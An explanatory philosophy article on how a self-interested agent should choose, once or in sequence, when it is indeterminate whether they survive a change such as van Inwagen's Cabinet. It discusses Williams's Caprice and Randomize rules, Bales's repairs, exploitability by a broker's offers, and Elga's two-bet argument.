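# Sequential choice and exploitability when it is indeterminate whether one survives

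## What choice does indeterminate survival create?

Survival is indeterminate when there is no fact of the matter whether the person before a change is the person after it, so further investigation could not settle the question. Philosophers of personal identity ask whether such cases are possible, and decision theorists ask how someone facing one ought to choose. The choice is especially hard for someone who cares only about their own future, because it is indeterminate whether the future at stake is theirs. It is harder still if they must choose several times, because choices that each look reasonable may together leave them worse off than necessary, whether or not they are counted as surviving.

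### The Cabinet

The standard example comes from Peter van Inwagen's 1990 book *Material Beings*. A person called Alpha steps into a machine, the Cabinet, which disrupts whoever is inside it. Its operator has set the dials so that the disruption is neither clearly survivable nor clearly fatal. Later a person steps out, and the bystanders name that person Omega. By stipulation, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Alpha is Omega. Philosophers disagree about what survival consists in, so van Inwagen lets each reader decide what the dials do. Readers will imagine damage to bodily life or to memory and character, depending on which they think survival requires.

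The Cabinet differs from most unclear deaths because there is definitely a person before and definitely a person after. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, contrasts it with the phrase "the present King of France", spoken in 1792, when it was unclear whether Louis XVI still reigned. That phrase may refer to nobody. "Alpha" and "Omega" each refer to someone, but there is no answer to whether they refer to the same person.

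Van Inwagen's argument that survival can be indeterminate starts from clear cases. Your life goes on if someone sticks a pin in your finger, but it ends if a bomb blows you to bits, even if God puts the bits back together at once. There is a long series of increasingly radical disruptions between these two cases, and it would be surprising if every one either definitely ended your life or definitely didn't. Anyone who thinks people are complex material things will find it hard to deny that, for some of these disruptions, it is indeterminate whether your life goes on.

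Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, develops the same idea with a range of operations, each of which replaces a different percentage of a patient's cells with exact duplicates, all at once. An operation that replaces nothing leaves the patient alive. One that replaces everything destroys the body and builds a replica, and many people think the replica is somebody else. If there were always a yes-or-no answer in between, at 30, 50 or 70 per cent, there would have to be a critical set of cells whose replacement the patient would survive, though replacing a few more would produce a new person. Nobody could ever locate this border, since whoever wakes up will be inclined to believe he is the original. For readers who think even the full replica is the patient, Parfit describes a second range in which the new cells match the old ones less and less, until at the far end the surgeons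 build a replica of Greta Garbo.

Parfit allows that every such question could have an answer if each of us were a soul or "Cartesian Ego", an immaterial thing whose existence is all or nothing. He thinks we might have been such souls but sees no good evidence that we are. A reader who believes in them can reject the Cabinet here, along with everything that follows.

The best-known objection comes from Gareth Evans, who argued in 1978 that identity cannot be vague. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Then Alpha has the property of being indeterminately identical with Omega. Omega lacks that property, since Omega is definitely Omega. Things with different properties cannot be identical, so Alpha is not Omega, and their identity is not indeterminate after all.

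Van Inwagen rejects the step about Omega. He holds that if Alpha has a property, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, then it cannot be determinately true that Omega lacks that property, even when the property is Evans's odd one. He does not claim to prove this, but he thinks the burden of proof was on Evans and that convincing examples count for more than a clever deduction against them. This will not persuade anyone who finds Evans's step obvious, but the decision problem does not depend on the dispute. J. Robert G. Williams, who turned the Cabinet into a problem about choice, is neutral in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) on whether the indeterminacy lies in the world or in our words. Evans never denied that the way we use words can leave an identity sentence without a settled truth value.

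### Sharpenings

To reason about a missing fact, we need a way to represent it. In a row of colour patches that runs from clear red to clear orange, our use of the word "red" does not fix exactly where red stops. We can draw a line anywhere in the unclear stretch, as long as we leave the clear cases alone and never count a patch as red without also counting every redder patch as red. Each permitted line is a *sharpening*, which is one admissible way of settling every indeterminate question.

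A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. So "Alpha is human" is determinately true, while "Alpha is Omega" is indeterminate. "Either Alpha is Omega or Alpha is not Omega" is determinately true, even though neither half is. Since each sharpening makes Alpha either Omega or not Omega, a table of his prospects needs only two columns, with none for half-surviving.

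Philosophers call this general approach supervaluationism. Its main rival here is epistemicism, the view that there is one correct line between red and not-red, and between surviving and not surviving, but that we cannot know where it is. An epistemicist would say that Alpha merely doesn't know whether he would survive, and that he should work out the odds.

### The broker's offer

Alpha is certain that he will soon enter the Cabinet, and a broker offers him a contract under which he pays a small sum now, perhaps 100 dollars, and Omega will receive thousands. Alpha is entirely selfish, but he will happily give up something today for a much larger gain to himself later. He would sign at once if he were certain that he was Omega, and would spend the money on a few last nights of partying if he were certain that he was not.

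The offer adapts a case from Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970). Two people are about to go through a process that might seem to move each person's mind into the other's body. Beforehand, each must choose, on selfish grounds, which of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and which will be tortured.

The broker's version assumes that identity is what matters to Alpha, so he cares about Omega's riches if and only if he is Omega. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) denies that identity is what matters in survival. He holds that relations such as psychological continuity matter instead, most of which come in degrees.

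J. Robert G. Williams measures Alpha's preferences in units of utility, or "utils", and values each outcome by adding up its parts. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet counts for −100, extra years after it add 100, riches add 100, and a party adds 10. If Alpha invests and is Omega, he gets the extra years and the riches but no party, for −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. If he invests and is not Omega, he has only the life up to the Cabinet, at −100. If he rejects the offer and is Omega, he gets the extra years and the party, for −100 + 100 + 10 = +10. If he rejects it and is not Omega, he has the short life with a party at the end, for −100 + 10 = −90.

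| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

The large numbers for length of life are the same for both acts within each column, so they give no reason to prefer either act. The relevant difference is that investing is better by 90 in the left column and worse by 10 in the right.

### Why the usual arithmetic fails

Ordinary decision theory has a method for tables like this, which Williams illustrates with a different machine, the *chancy* Cabinet. Anyone who enters it has a 50 per cent chance of passing through unscathed. Otherwise the machine destroys him and builds someone who is determinately a different person. Alpha does not know which will happen, but he knows the chances, so he can calculate the *expected utility* of each act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

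- Invest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Reject: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so Alpha should invest if his chance of survival is 50 per cent. Investing gains him 90 if he survives and loses him 10 if he does not, so it has the higher expected utility whenever his chance of survival is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, he should keep his money.

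The utilities in the original Cabinet can stay as they were. One might object that an indeterminate adventure damages a person's memories and plans even if he survives it, which would make the extra years worth less. Williams replies that we can balance the losses with gains, for example by having the machine erase some traumatic memories too, and that the exact numbers don't matter much anyway. The probabilities used as weights are harder to justify. Alpha may know precisely where every particle in Omega's body will end up, which leaves him nothing to be unsure about and no obvious source for a probability of survival. His confidence that he will survive should be 1 on a sharpening where he is Omega and 0 on one where he is not.

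Bernard Williams had already described what it is like to face this kind of indeterminacy. Suppose you learn that one person in a group of five, which includes you, is going to get hurt. Your fear is mixed with hope, and both are directed at the moment when it turns out to be you or someone else. When survival is indeterminate, no such moment is coming. Imagining the pain as yours implicitly assumes that you survive, and deciding that you cannot imagine it that way seems to assume that you don't, but the question has no answer. Stipulating an answer does not help either. Lawyers can award a strangely altered piece of property to somebody because it has to go to somebody, but Williams could see no sense in a person's redirecting his fears in response to that kind of ruling. Williams is discussing fear rather than investment, so his argument does not prove that Alpha lacks probabilities, but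 it does make it hard to treat Alpha's situation as equivalent to the chancy Cabinet.

Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, measures how determinate a claim is by the share of sharpenings on which it is true. If Alpha is Omega on half of them, it may seem that we can enter 0.5 at the head of each column and proceed as before.

One can do that only by adding a theory of how belief should respond to indeterminacy, and Williams sets out four that fit the same sharpenings. On the first, you should completely reject a claim you know to be indeterminate, and on the second, you should accept it. On the third, truth comes in degrees and you should match your confidence to the share of sharpenings on which the claim is true, which would bring back the arithmetic of the chancy Cabinet. On the fourth, truth does not come in degrees. Exactly one sharpening is correct,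 it is indeterminate which, and none of the other three pieces of advice is determinately right. The shortcut therefore assumes what is in dispute. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams instead proposes rules that need no probability of survival. Alpha may act on either sharpening (Caprice), and should choose between them at random (Randomize).

### Decision trees and sure loss

The table covers a single choice. Decision theorists represent a series of choices with a *decision tree*. The branches at each fork, or node, are the options the agent must choose from, though at some forks chance selects the branch. A path from the first fork to the end of a branch is a course of action, and each path ends in a payoff. For Alpha, the payoff is a pair of numbers, one for the sharpenings on which he is Omega and one for those on which he is not.

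An invented case shows what can go wrong. Before Alpha decides about the contract, the broker offers to sell him a useless brochure. Buying it would leave him 5 utils worse off. Whether or not he buys it, he then invests or rejects on the usual terms. The decision tree has two stages and four paths.

| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| No brochure, invest | +100 | −100 |
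| No brochure, reject | +10 | −90 |
| Brochure, invest | +95 | −105 |
| Brochure, reject | +5 | −95 |

The second and fourth rows show that buying the brochure and then rejecting the contract leaves Alpha 5 utils worse off whether or not he is Omega. He can therefore be sure that he has wasted 5 utils without having any view about whether he survives. This is a *sure loss*, a course of action that is worse on every sharpening than another available course. The loss is comparative, since Alpha's payoff on the left is still positive but lower than it had to be.

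A sure loss also requires that the *same* alternative do better on every sharpening. Suppose the broker let Alpha put in half the money for half the return, keeping enough for half a party, and utility scaled accordingly. The payoffs would be +55 and −95. Investing in full does better in the left column and rejecting does better in the right, so the half-investment is not the best option on any sharpening. But the half-investment is not a sure loss, because neither alternative does better in both columns.

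Alpha can easily avoid buying the brochure, because buying it is a mistake on every sharpening. But the broker might come back after Alpha has invested and offer to buy out the contract for part of what he paid. Investing and selling can each be the best choice on some sharpening, so Alpha can't rule out either in the same way, even though doing both guarantees a loss.

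## What should such an agent do when it chooses only once?

The broker's buyback offer is a problem only if Alpha is permitted to invest and also permitted to sell afterwards. Whether he is permitted to do so depends on the rule for single choices, and any such rule has to start from what Alpha believes and wants.

### A set-valued state of mind

Ordinary decision theory represents a person's state of mind with a probability function, which gives their credence, or degree of belief, in each claim, and a utility function, which measures how much they want each outcome. Alpha's knowledge of the physical facts does not determine a single pair of functions, so J. Robert G. Williams works out a separate pair for each sharpening.

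The recipe for credences starts from possible worlds, which here are complete arrangements of particles. Alpha can have perfectly ordinary credences about which arrangement is the actual one. Once we fix a sharpening, "Alpha survives as Omega" is either true or false at each world, and his credence in it is the total credence he gives to the worlds where it is true. For a claim q and a sharpening s,

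P_s(q) = Σ_w c(w) × |q|_{s,w}

where c(w) is his credence in world w, and |q|_{s,w} is 1 if q is true at w on that sharpening and 0 if it is false.

If Alpha is certain that he will enter the Cabinet, this gives him a credence in surviving of 1 on the sharpenings where he is Omega and 0 on the rest. If he is only half confident that he will enter, because he may be having a bad dream from which he will wake unharmed, those credences are 1 and 0.5.

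Utilities work the same way. Omega's riches add 100 to Alpha's utility on the sharpenings where he is Omega and nothing on the others. Alpha therefore has a *set-valued state of mind*, which consists of one credence-utility pair for each sharpening. Williams calls such a state "mushy". Only one indeterminate question matters to the broker's offer, so the pairs fall into two groups, shown as the two columns of Alpha's table.

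Williams adapts this model from work on ordinary ignorance. You can be exactly half confident that a fair coin will land heads, but you may have no exact credence about the state of the economy some years from now. Isaac Levi and others represent that kind of open-mindedness by a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise credence*. If one of Levi's sets contains two probability functions, it also contains every mixture of the two. In Alpha's set, however, the only credences in survival are 1 and 0, because no sharpening makes him half Omega. Much of the disagreement about single choices is over whether his set should include the credences in between.

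Indeterminacy does not always produce such a gap. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the made-up word "hails" means heads or tails. Your credence that a fair coin will land hails should be 0.5 on both sharpenings, even though you know the claim is indeterminate.

### Caprice and Randomize

An agent with a set of pairs still needs a rule for choosing between acts. An act is best on a pair if it has the highest expected utility according to that pair. Many theorists accept that an act is impermissible if it is not best on any pair in the set. *Caprice*, named by Brian Weatherson, adds the converse, so that an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one pair. Investing is best on pairs where Alpha is Omega (+100 against +10), and rejecting is best on pairs where he is not (−90 against −100). Caprice therefore permits him to do either.

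Levi would add a second test, which Caprice lacks. From the acts that pass the first test, Alpha should pick the one with the best worst case. Investing could leave him at −100 and rejecting cannot leave him below −90, so under Levi's rule he always rejects.

Williams is looking for a theory that makes sense of *inconstant* behaviour, in which Alpha would sometimes invest and sometimes reject if he faced the same offer many times. (The offer could be made to duplicates of Alpha, or to Alpha himself with his memory wiped after each trial.) Caprice permits this pattern but does not predict it. Caprice also permits Alpha to side dogmatically with survival on every trial, to side with survival only when the prize is large, or to always follow Levi's pessimistic worst-case test.

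*Randomize* rules out these fixed policies. If investing is best on a share k of the sharpenings and rejecting is best on the rest, Alpha should choose at random, investing with probability k and rejecting with probability 1 − k. (If there are infinitely many sharpenings, he needs a measure to define these shares.) People do something like this when they want two cupcakes equally and just take one. Like them, Alpha chooses one of his original acts rather than choosing to let a coin decide.

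Williams applies Randomize to speech. Affirming a sentence is worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and these values are reversed for denying it. Suppose there are 100 admissible ways to draw the line between red and not-red along a row of colour patches. If a patch counts as red on 80 of them, a speaker who follows Randomize has an 80 per cent chance of calling it red. The claim that the line falls exactly between two particular neighbours is true on only one of these ways, so the speaker has a 99 per cent chance of denying it. This fits people's tendency to find such claims plainly false, whereas an epistemicist should say only that each is very improbable.

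Randomize is less plausible when money is at stake, because the probability of choosing an act depends only on the share of sharpenings on which it is best, not on how much better it is. If Alpha is Omega on 5 per cent of the sharpenings, he will invest with a 5 per cent chance whether the prize for Omega is worth 20 utils or 2,000. An Alpha facing the chancy Cabinet, with a 5 per cent chance of survival, would invest for the larger prize but not for the smaller one.

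### The case against a fixed policy

Alpha could avoid inconstant behaviour by always investing, always rejecting, or investing only when the prize passes some threshold. Williams argues against all three policies, but he presents this as a reason to explore inconstant behaviour rather than a proof that it is right.

Suppose it is right for a selfish Alpha to reject the contract however much Omega would receive. Then Omega's welfare should make no difference to what Alpha does. But if identity is what matters in survival, a selfish person's acts should be sensitive to someone's welfare if and only if that someone is himself. So Alpha is not Omega, which contradicts the stipulation that it is indeterminate whether he is. The claim that Alpha should always invest also contradicts this stipulation, because if Omega's welfare should always count for Alpha, then Alpha is Omega.

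Both steps require the link between identity and self-interest to hold determinately. Parfit would reject that link. If Omega will be psychologically continuous enough with Alpha, a follower of Parfit can tell Alpha to invest without first settling whether Alpha is Omega.

The case against always rejecting also has a gap, because it assumes that someone who turns down every prize is ignoring Omega's interests, when he might just be cautious. Suppose Alpha can give up 10 utils now to spare Omega a torture worth −500. If he does, he ends up at −10 if he is Omega and −110 if he is not. If he doesn't, he ends up at −500 or −100. By Levi's worst-case test, he should give up the 10 utils, even though by the same test he should reject every investment. This Alpha takes Omega's pains into account but not Omega's riches. Williams could reply that a selfish person also has reason to care about his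 own riches, but that is an objection to extreme caution, and it needs an argument beyond the one about identity.

The threshold policy is the most natural of the fixed policies, because someone who gave survival a single weight p between 0 and 1 would follow it. Under this policy, Alpha should invest when pR is greater than 10, where R is the prize's value in utils if he survives and 10 is the value of the party he gives up. At the original prize, he invests exactly when p exceeds 0.1, as he would in the chancy Cabinet. At a weight of 0.5 the prize must be worth more than 20 utils, and at 0.05 more than 200.

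This policy is compatible with the importance of identity, so Williams needs a different argument against it. He asks what the weight p could be. An epistemicist would say it measures Alpha's ignorance of a hidden fact. Alternatively, truth could come in degrees, and p could be the degree to which it is true that Alpha is Omega. Williams develops the second idea in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* and thinks it is the best way for a non-epistemicist to defend a threshold. Someone who rejects both accounts of vagueness has no fixed policy left and must fall back on inconstancy.

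That last step persuades only people who already reject both accounts. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, gives a reason to doubt epistemicism. When you are ordinarily uncertain about something, it makes sense to wonder about it, look for evidence and hope that it turns out one way, but all of this seems out of place when you know that there is no fact to discover. The article, which is about moral choices, is more favorable to degrees of truth. It calls them the most promising of the theories that revise classical logic or the classical account of truth, though it does not recommend any theory over the rest. A degree theorist can therefore keep the threshold.

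### What "permissible" means here

Under Caprice, investing and rejecting are both permissible, which is odd on Williams's own view. On every sharpening, either Alpha ought to invest or Alpha ought to reject, but not both. So it should be determinately true that exactly one of the acts is permissible, and indeterminate which one.

Several philosophers accept this kind of conclusion in other settings. In Tom Dougherty's example, someone can save either a friend or some strangers. Saving the friend is permissible if there are few strangers and wrong if there are very many, so for some number in between it is indeterminate whether saving the friend is permissible. Susanna Rinard defends a similar view about people with imprecise credences. As Williams reads her, her rule would make it indeterminate how Alpha should act. That may be true, but it doesn't help Alpha decide, because Alpha can't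 make it indeterminate whether a contract is signed.

In *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (2011), Williams replies by separating two kinds of permission. An act is "weakly permissible" if a neutral audience, one that takes no stand on indeterminate questions, is in no position to call it wrong. Anyone who criticises Alpha for investing must assume that he is not Omega, and anyone who criticises him for rejecting must assume that he is. Williams compares weakly permissible acts to those a state has decriminalised but not made legal. Nobody will punish Alpha, but it remains indeterminate whether he did what he ought to have done.

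This also explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Alpha chooses arbitrarily and could just as easily have chosen the opposite, so even if he thinks he chose correctly, he has to admit that his method was unreliable. Williams applies this point to a case where you have promised to bring someone a blue object and can take either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Taking the fork is not determinately wrong, so it passes the test for permissibility. Williams says that a moral agent will still take the spoon, because it is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

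Adam Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, argues that immunity from neutral criticism is harder to earn than Williams supposes. Bales first builds the preference for the spoon into Williams's rule. If some acts are determinately permissible, only those are worth choosing, and if none are, then every indeterminately permissible act is worth choosing. He then describes Alice, who is about to enter the Cabinet, from which After-Alice will emerge. Alice must pick one of three options:

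- *Wealth*: After-Alice receives $20,000.
- *Pittance*: After-Alice receives $1.
- *Generous*: After-Alice watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000.

Alice hates Bob and would prefer him to be poor. But if she is there to watch, she values his money as much as her own, out of family duty. She doesn't care how much money anyone else has. If After-Alice is Alice, Generous is best, followed by Wealth and then Pittance. If After-Alice is someone else, Wealth and Pittance are tied for best and Generous is worst, because Bob gets rich when Alice isn't there.

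No option is best on both sharpenings, so none is determinately permissible. Pittance is tied for best on one of them, so it is worth choosing under the rule. But choosing it would be absurd, since Wealth is just as good if After-Alice is someone else and $19,999 better if she is Alice. A neutral critic can point this out without taking a view on who After-Alice is. The case also counts against the view that there is no fact about whether an indeterminately permissible act is worth choosing, because Pittance is clearly not worth choosing.

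Caprice has the same fault, even with only two options. If Alice had to choose between Wealth and Pittance, Caprice would still permit Pittance, because it ties with Wealth on one sharpening. That tie means Pittance is not quite a sure loss, but it is never better than Wealth and sometimes worse.

Bales suggests a small repair called Modest, on which an indeterminately permissible act is worth choosing only if no alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some. Modest rules out Pittance but doesn't change the verdict on the broker's offer, because investing and rejecting are each better than the other on some sharpening. It also keeps the most controversial feature of Caprice.

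### The ban on compromise

Caprice forbids any act that is second best on every sharpening, however close to the best it comes. Williams illustrates this with a patient on the borderline between life and death, whose doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Suppose the excellent treatment is worth 100 to a living patient and uses resources worth 30 to other people, while the cheap one is worth 60 and uses resources worth 5.

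| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | +70 | −30 |
| Cheap treatment | +55 | −5 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive and thought the chances were even, the expected values would be 20 for the expensive treatment, 25 for the cheap one and 0 for doing nothing, so they should give the cheap treatment. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, and the doctors must give the expensive one or nothing. It does so even though the cheap treatment is never more than 15 worse than the best option, while each of the others could be at least 30 worse. Caprice would still forbid the cheap treatment if it were improved until it was only 1 worse than the best option for a living patient.

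Williams defends this by appealing to the meaning of "determinately". If the patient is alive, the doctors ought to give the expensive treatment, and if the patient is dead, they ought to give nothing. Either way, they ought not to give the cheap treatment. That claim is true on every sharpening, so it is determinately true.

The same reasoning fails badly under ordinary ignorance, as Williams shows with an example. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but you don't know which, and a flood is coming. Pulling a lever saves everyone if they are in A and drowns everyone if they are in B. Pressing a button does the reverse. If you do nothing, one miner will drown in either case. Doing nothing is obviously right, even though another act would be better whichever shaft the miners are in, because at even odds pulling the lever or pressing the button would drown five miners on average.

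Williams thinks that this marks the difference between ignorance and indeterminacy. But he also considers a version in which the miners will not enter a shaft for another half hour and the future is indeterminate, as some philosophers believe. By his reasoning, one would then have to gamble with ten lives rather than do nothing. Williams finds this unacceptable and takes it as a reason to deny that the future is indeterminate in the relevant sense. A critic could ask why the judgment in favour of the cheap treatment shouldn't be given the same weight. One reply is that in half an hour there will be a fact about where the miners are, whereas no later discovery will show whether the patient was alive. But it isn't obvious why this difference should make caution wrong in the patient's case.

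The difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy also matters in a simpler case, where doctors must decide only whether to switch off a patient's life support. If they don't know whether the patient is alive, they should probably keep it on, since the harm of killing someone outweighs the savings, but if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's view permits them to switch it off.

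Bales sees some appeal on both sides. Someone who thinks determinately impermissible acts are never worth choosing can accept Modest and the ban that comes with it. But those who think choosing under indeterminacy is like choosing under uncertainty will want to allow hedging, and they then need a rule for how much to allow.

A rule that allowed every act that passes the test Pittance failed would be too permissive. Bales describes Bertha, who is selfish and will enter the Cabinet in a week. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 go to After-Bertha, or have $50.01 go to each of them. Compared with taking the $100, splitting the money gains Bertha two cents if she is After-Bertha and loses her $49.99 if she isn't. The rule would let her split the money, because no alternative is at least as good on both sharpenings, but splitting it is a terrible hedge.

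Bales's other rule, Cardinal Hedging, avoids this by adding up each act's value across all the sharpenings and choosing the act with the highest total. The totals for Bertha are $200 for taking the money now, $1,000 for leaving it to After-Bertha and $150.03 for splitting it, so under this rule she should leave it to After-Bertha. The patient's options total 40, 50 and 0, so the rule selects the cheap treatment, which totals 50. It also selects investing for Alpha, since the total is 0 for investing and −80 for not investing.

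These totals are twice the expected values from a 50 per cent chance. Bales also allows the sharpenings to have unequal weights, and the rule then works like using any other single weight p. The inconstancy that Williams wanted remains only where there are ties. Lennertz (2022) raises a related worry about people with imprecise credences. If someone must always act on one particular precise credence from their set, it is hard to see how that isn't simply their credence.

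Another repair would keep some of the openness by replacing the sharpenings with a set of graded opinions about them. Alpha would then have a range of weights for survival instead of just 1 and 0, and an act would be permissible if it was best on at least one weight in the range. With the numbers above, the cheap treatment is best when the weight on the patient's being alive is between about 0.08 and 0.63. If the doctors' set contains every weight from 0 to 1, they may choose any of the three treatments. If it runs only from 0.2 to 0.6, they must choose the cheap one.

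The repair also changes the broker's case. If Alpha's weights run from 0.2 to 0.6, they are all above 0.1, so he must invest at the original prize. He must also invest for any prize above 50 utils and reject any prize below about 17. He may do either if the prize is between those figures. This is easier to believe than Randomize's implication that the size of the prize doesn't matter, but it gives Alpha much less freedom than Caprice did.

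Some compromises remain forbidden even when Alpha chooses only once. Suppose he can arrange for Omega to receive something worth 100, borrow for a party worth 100 and leave Omega to repay the loan in full, or take a treat worth 45 now. The gift is worth 100 to him if he is Omega and nothing if he isn't, and the loan's payoffs are the reverse. If p is the weight on his being Omega, the gift is worth 100p and the loan 100(1 − p), so one of them is always worth at least 50. The treat is therefore never best, although it is the only option that guarantees him anything. A treat worth 55 would be best for weights between 0.45 and 0.55. Anyone who thinks Alpha may take the treat worth 45 needs a rule that favors safety itself, as Levi's worst-case test does, and that rule must not first discard every act that is never best.

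It is also unclear where the graded opinions would come from. Williams thinks that adding intermediate credences to Alpha's set would be ad hoc, because Alpha has no sharpening to base them on and no hidden fact to be unsure about. The share of sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega could supply a number, but Randomize already uses that share as the chance that Alpha will invest. Treating it instead as his confidence that he will survive gives different advice. If the share is one half, an Alpha who is 50 per cent confident of surviving should always accept the broker's original offer, while an Alpha who follows Randomize will turn it down half the time.

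## How can two permissible choices add up to a certain loss?

When the broker comes back, Alpha has already paid his 100 dollars and can no longer reject the contract. The broker offers to return half the money, enough for a mediocre party, if Alpha agrees to change the contract so that nobody receives anything. Williams counts the mediocre party as 5 utils, half the value of the original one. If Alpha agrees, he ends up at −100 + 100 + 5 = +5 if he is Omega and at −100 + 5 = −95 if he is not.

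| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the contract | +10 | −90 |
| Invest, then keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Invest, then cancel | +5 | −95 |

If Alpha is not Omega, he gains from the refund because the contract would never have benefited him, and cancelling is better than keeping by 5. If he is Omega, he would be giving up a fortune for a second-rate party, and cancelling is worse by 95. Each option is best on some sharpening, so Caprice permits either, just as it permitted him to invest or to reject. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he is 5 utils worse off on both sharpenings than if he had rejected the contract, so the loss is determinate. Alpha is 50 dollars poorer, Omega gets nothing, and the broker keeps the difference.

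Neither investing nor cancelling is a mistake on every sharpening, unlike buying the useless brochure. Investing might be the first step towards +100, and by the time he cancels, the option that beats cancelling on both sharpenings is no longer available.

Two acts can each be permissible even if doing both is forbidden. Williams gives the example of dating: you may go out with B and you may go out with C, but usually not with both at once. The buyback is more awkward because the acts happen in sequence, and we judge the second knowing that Alpha has already done the first. It is unclear whether signing the cancellation is permissible, because he is taking a buyback, or impermissible, because he is completing a losing pair. Williams thinks the case shows that an agent has to coordinate later acts with earlier ones, and that a rule for single choices isn't enough to ensure this.

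### Permitting a loss and forcing one

Caprice permits the losing path but never requires it. An Alpha who always sides with survival invests and keeps the contract, while an Alpha who always sides against survival rejects the contract. Both obey Caprice throughout, and neither faces a certain loss.

Randomize is worse, because it forbids both of these policies. Suppose Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings and chooses at random afresh at each fork. He has a 50 per cent chance of investing and, if he invests, a 50 per cent chance of cancelling, so he has a 25 per cent chance of taking the losing path. A single Alpha may avoid the loss, but if the broker made the same two offers to a hundred duplicates of him, the broker could expect to collect from about 25 of them. More generally, if Alpha is Omega on a share k of the sharpenings, his chance of taking the losing path is k(1 − k), which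 is never more than a quarter and falls to 4.75 per cent when k is 5 per cent.

Some states of mind require a person to make choices that guarantee a loss. The traditional example is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. If he values tickets in the usual way, he will gladly pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket can win, so he spends $1.10 and gets back a dollar.

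The objection to Caprice is that it permits each step of a course that is bad for Alpha whoever Omega is. It doesn't require Alpha to take that course, so the broker can't count on a profit. Randomize, if applied afresh at each choice, permits the same steps and also requires Alpha to run a definite risk of taking them all.

### Seeing the second offer coming

One might blame Alpha's ignorance of what the broker has planned. So let the broker announce both offers at the start.

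This would help if Alpha knew that he was going to cancel. Investing would then lead to +5 or −95, rejecting would lead to +10 or −90, and he would reject on either sharpening. But an Alpha who follows Randomize knows only that he has a 50 per cent chance of cancelling. On the sharpening where he is Omega, investing is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5,

against 10 for rejecting. Where he is not Omega, investing is worth −97.5 and rejecting is worth −90. Each act is still best on one sharpening, so Caprice still permits both. On the survival sharpening, the chance of cancelling would have to exceed 90/95, or about 95 per cent, before investing stopped being the better act. Alpha can see the trap perfectly well and still have permission to walk towards it.

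An agent with a single weight p on survival never takes the losing path of investing and then cancelling. He prefers investing and keeping the contract to rejecting it only if p is at least 0.1, and he prefers cancelling to keeping it only if p is at most 0.05, so no value of p meets both conditions. The exact figures don't matter much, because the expected value of investing and cancelling is 5 below that of rejecting whatever p is. If he would rather cancel than keep the contract, the best he can get by investing is worse than rejecting, so he never invests.

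At least at the original prize, Alpha avoids the certain loss if he has the range of graded opinions considered as a repair for single choices, instead of only the extreme weights 0 and 1. With any weight from 0.2 to 0.6, he must invest, as before, and he must also keep the contract because the weight is above 0.05.

The broker only has to offer a smaller prize. If Omega's riches are worth 20 utils instead of 100, investing and keeping the contract gives +20 or −100, which beats rejecting when p is above 0.5. Cancelling still gives +5 or −95, which beats keeping when p is below 0.25. A range from 0.2 to 0.6 includes weights above 0.5 and weights below 0.25, so Alpha may invest using a weight of 0.6, then cancel using a weight of 0.2, and lose his 5 utils.

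If the range is narrower, the broker can still guarantee a loss, though a smaller one. He picks a prize for which the tipping point between investing and rejecting falls inside the range, then offers a refund close enough to the full price that the tipping point for cancelling falls inside it too. An agent can avoid this vulnerability only if the range is a single number.

### Elga's two bets

Philosophers had already encountered this difficulty in work on ordinary ignorance. Elga (2010) uses it in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences.

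If a biased coin has landed heads on 83 per cent of several thousand tosses, you should be close to 83 per cent confident that it will land heads next time. But suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact figure seems silly, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Many philosophers would represent your opinion by an imprecise credence, a range such as 10 to 80 per cent.

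Elga asks what someone with that range should do when offered two bets on a claim H:

- *Bet A*: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- *Bet B*: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming. Bet B arrives as soon as you have decided about Bet A, and in between you learn nothing and don't change your opinion about H. You care only about money, and each dollar matters as much as the last.

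Accepting both bets earns you $5 whatever happens. It can still be rational to accept only one, since someone 80 per cent confident in H expects to make $10 from Bet B alone. But rejecting both leaves you with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet.

People with precise credences always accept at least one of the two bets. If your credence in H is x, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 60 per cent, and Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 40 per cent. Every possible value of x meets at least one of these conditions.

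A range can include some probabilities at which Bet A has a negative expected value and others at which Bet B does. At 80 per cent, Bet A has an expected value of −$5, and at 10 per cent, Bet B has an expected value of −$7.50. A rule like Caprice lets you turn down Bet A because of the 80 per cent figure and, moments later, turn down Bet B because of the 10 per cent figure. These numbers, like the broker's prize, are only for convenience, and Elga points out that suitable bets exist for any imprecise credence.

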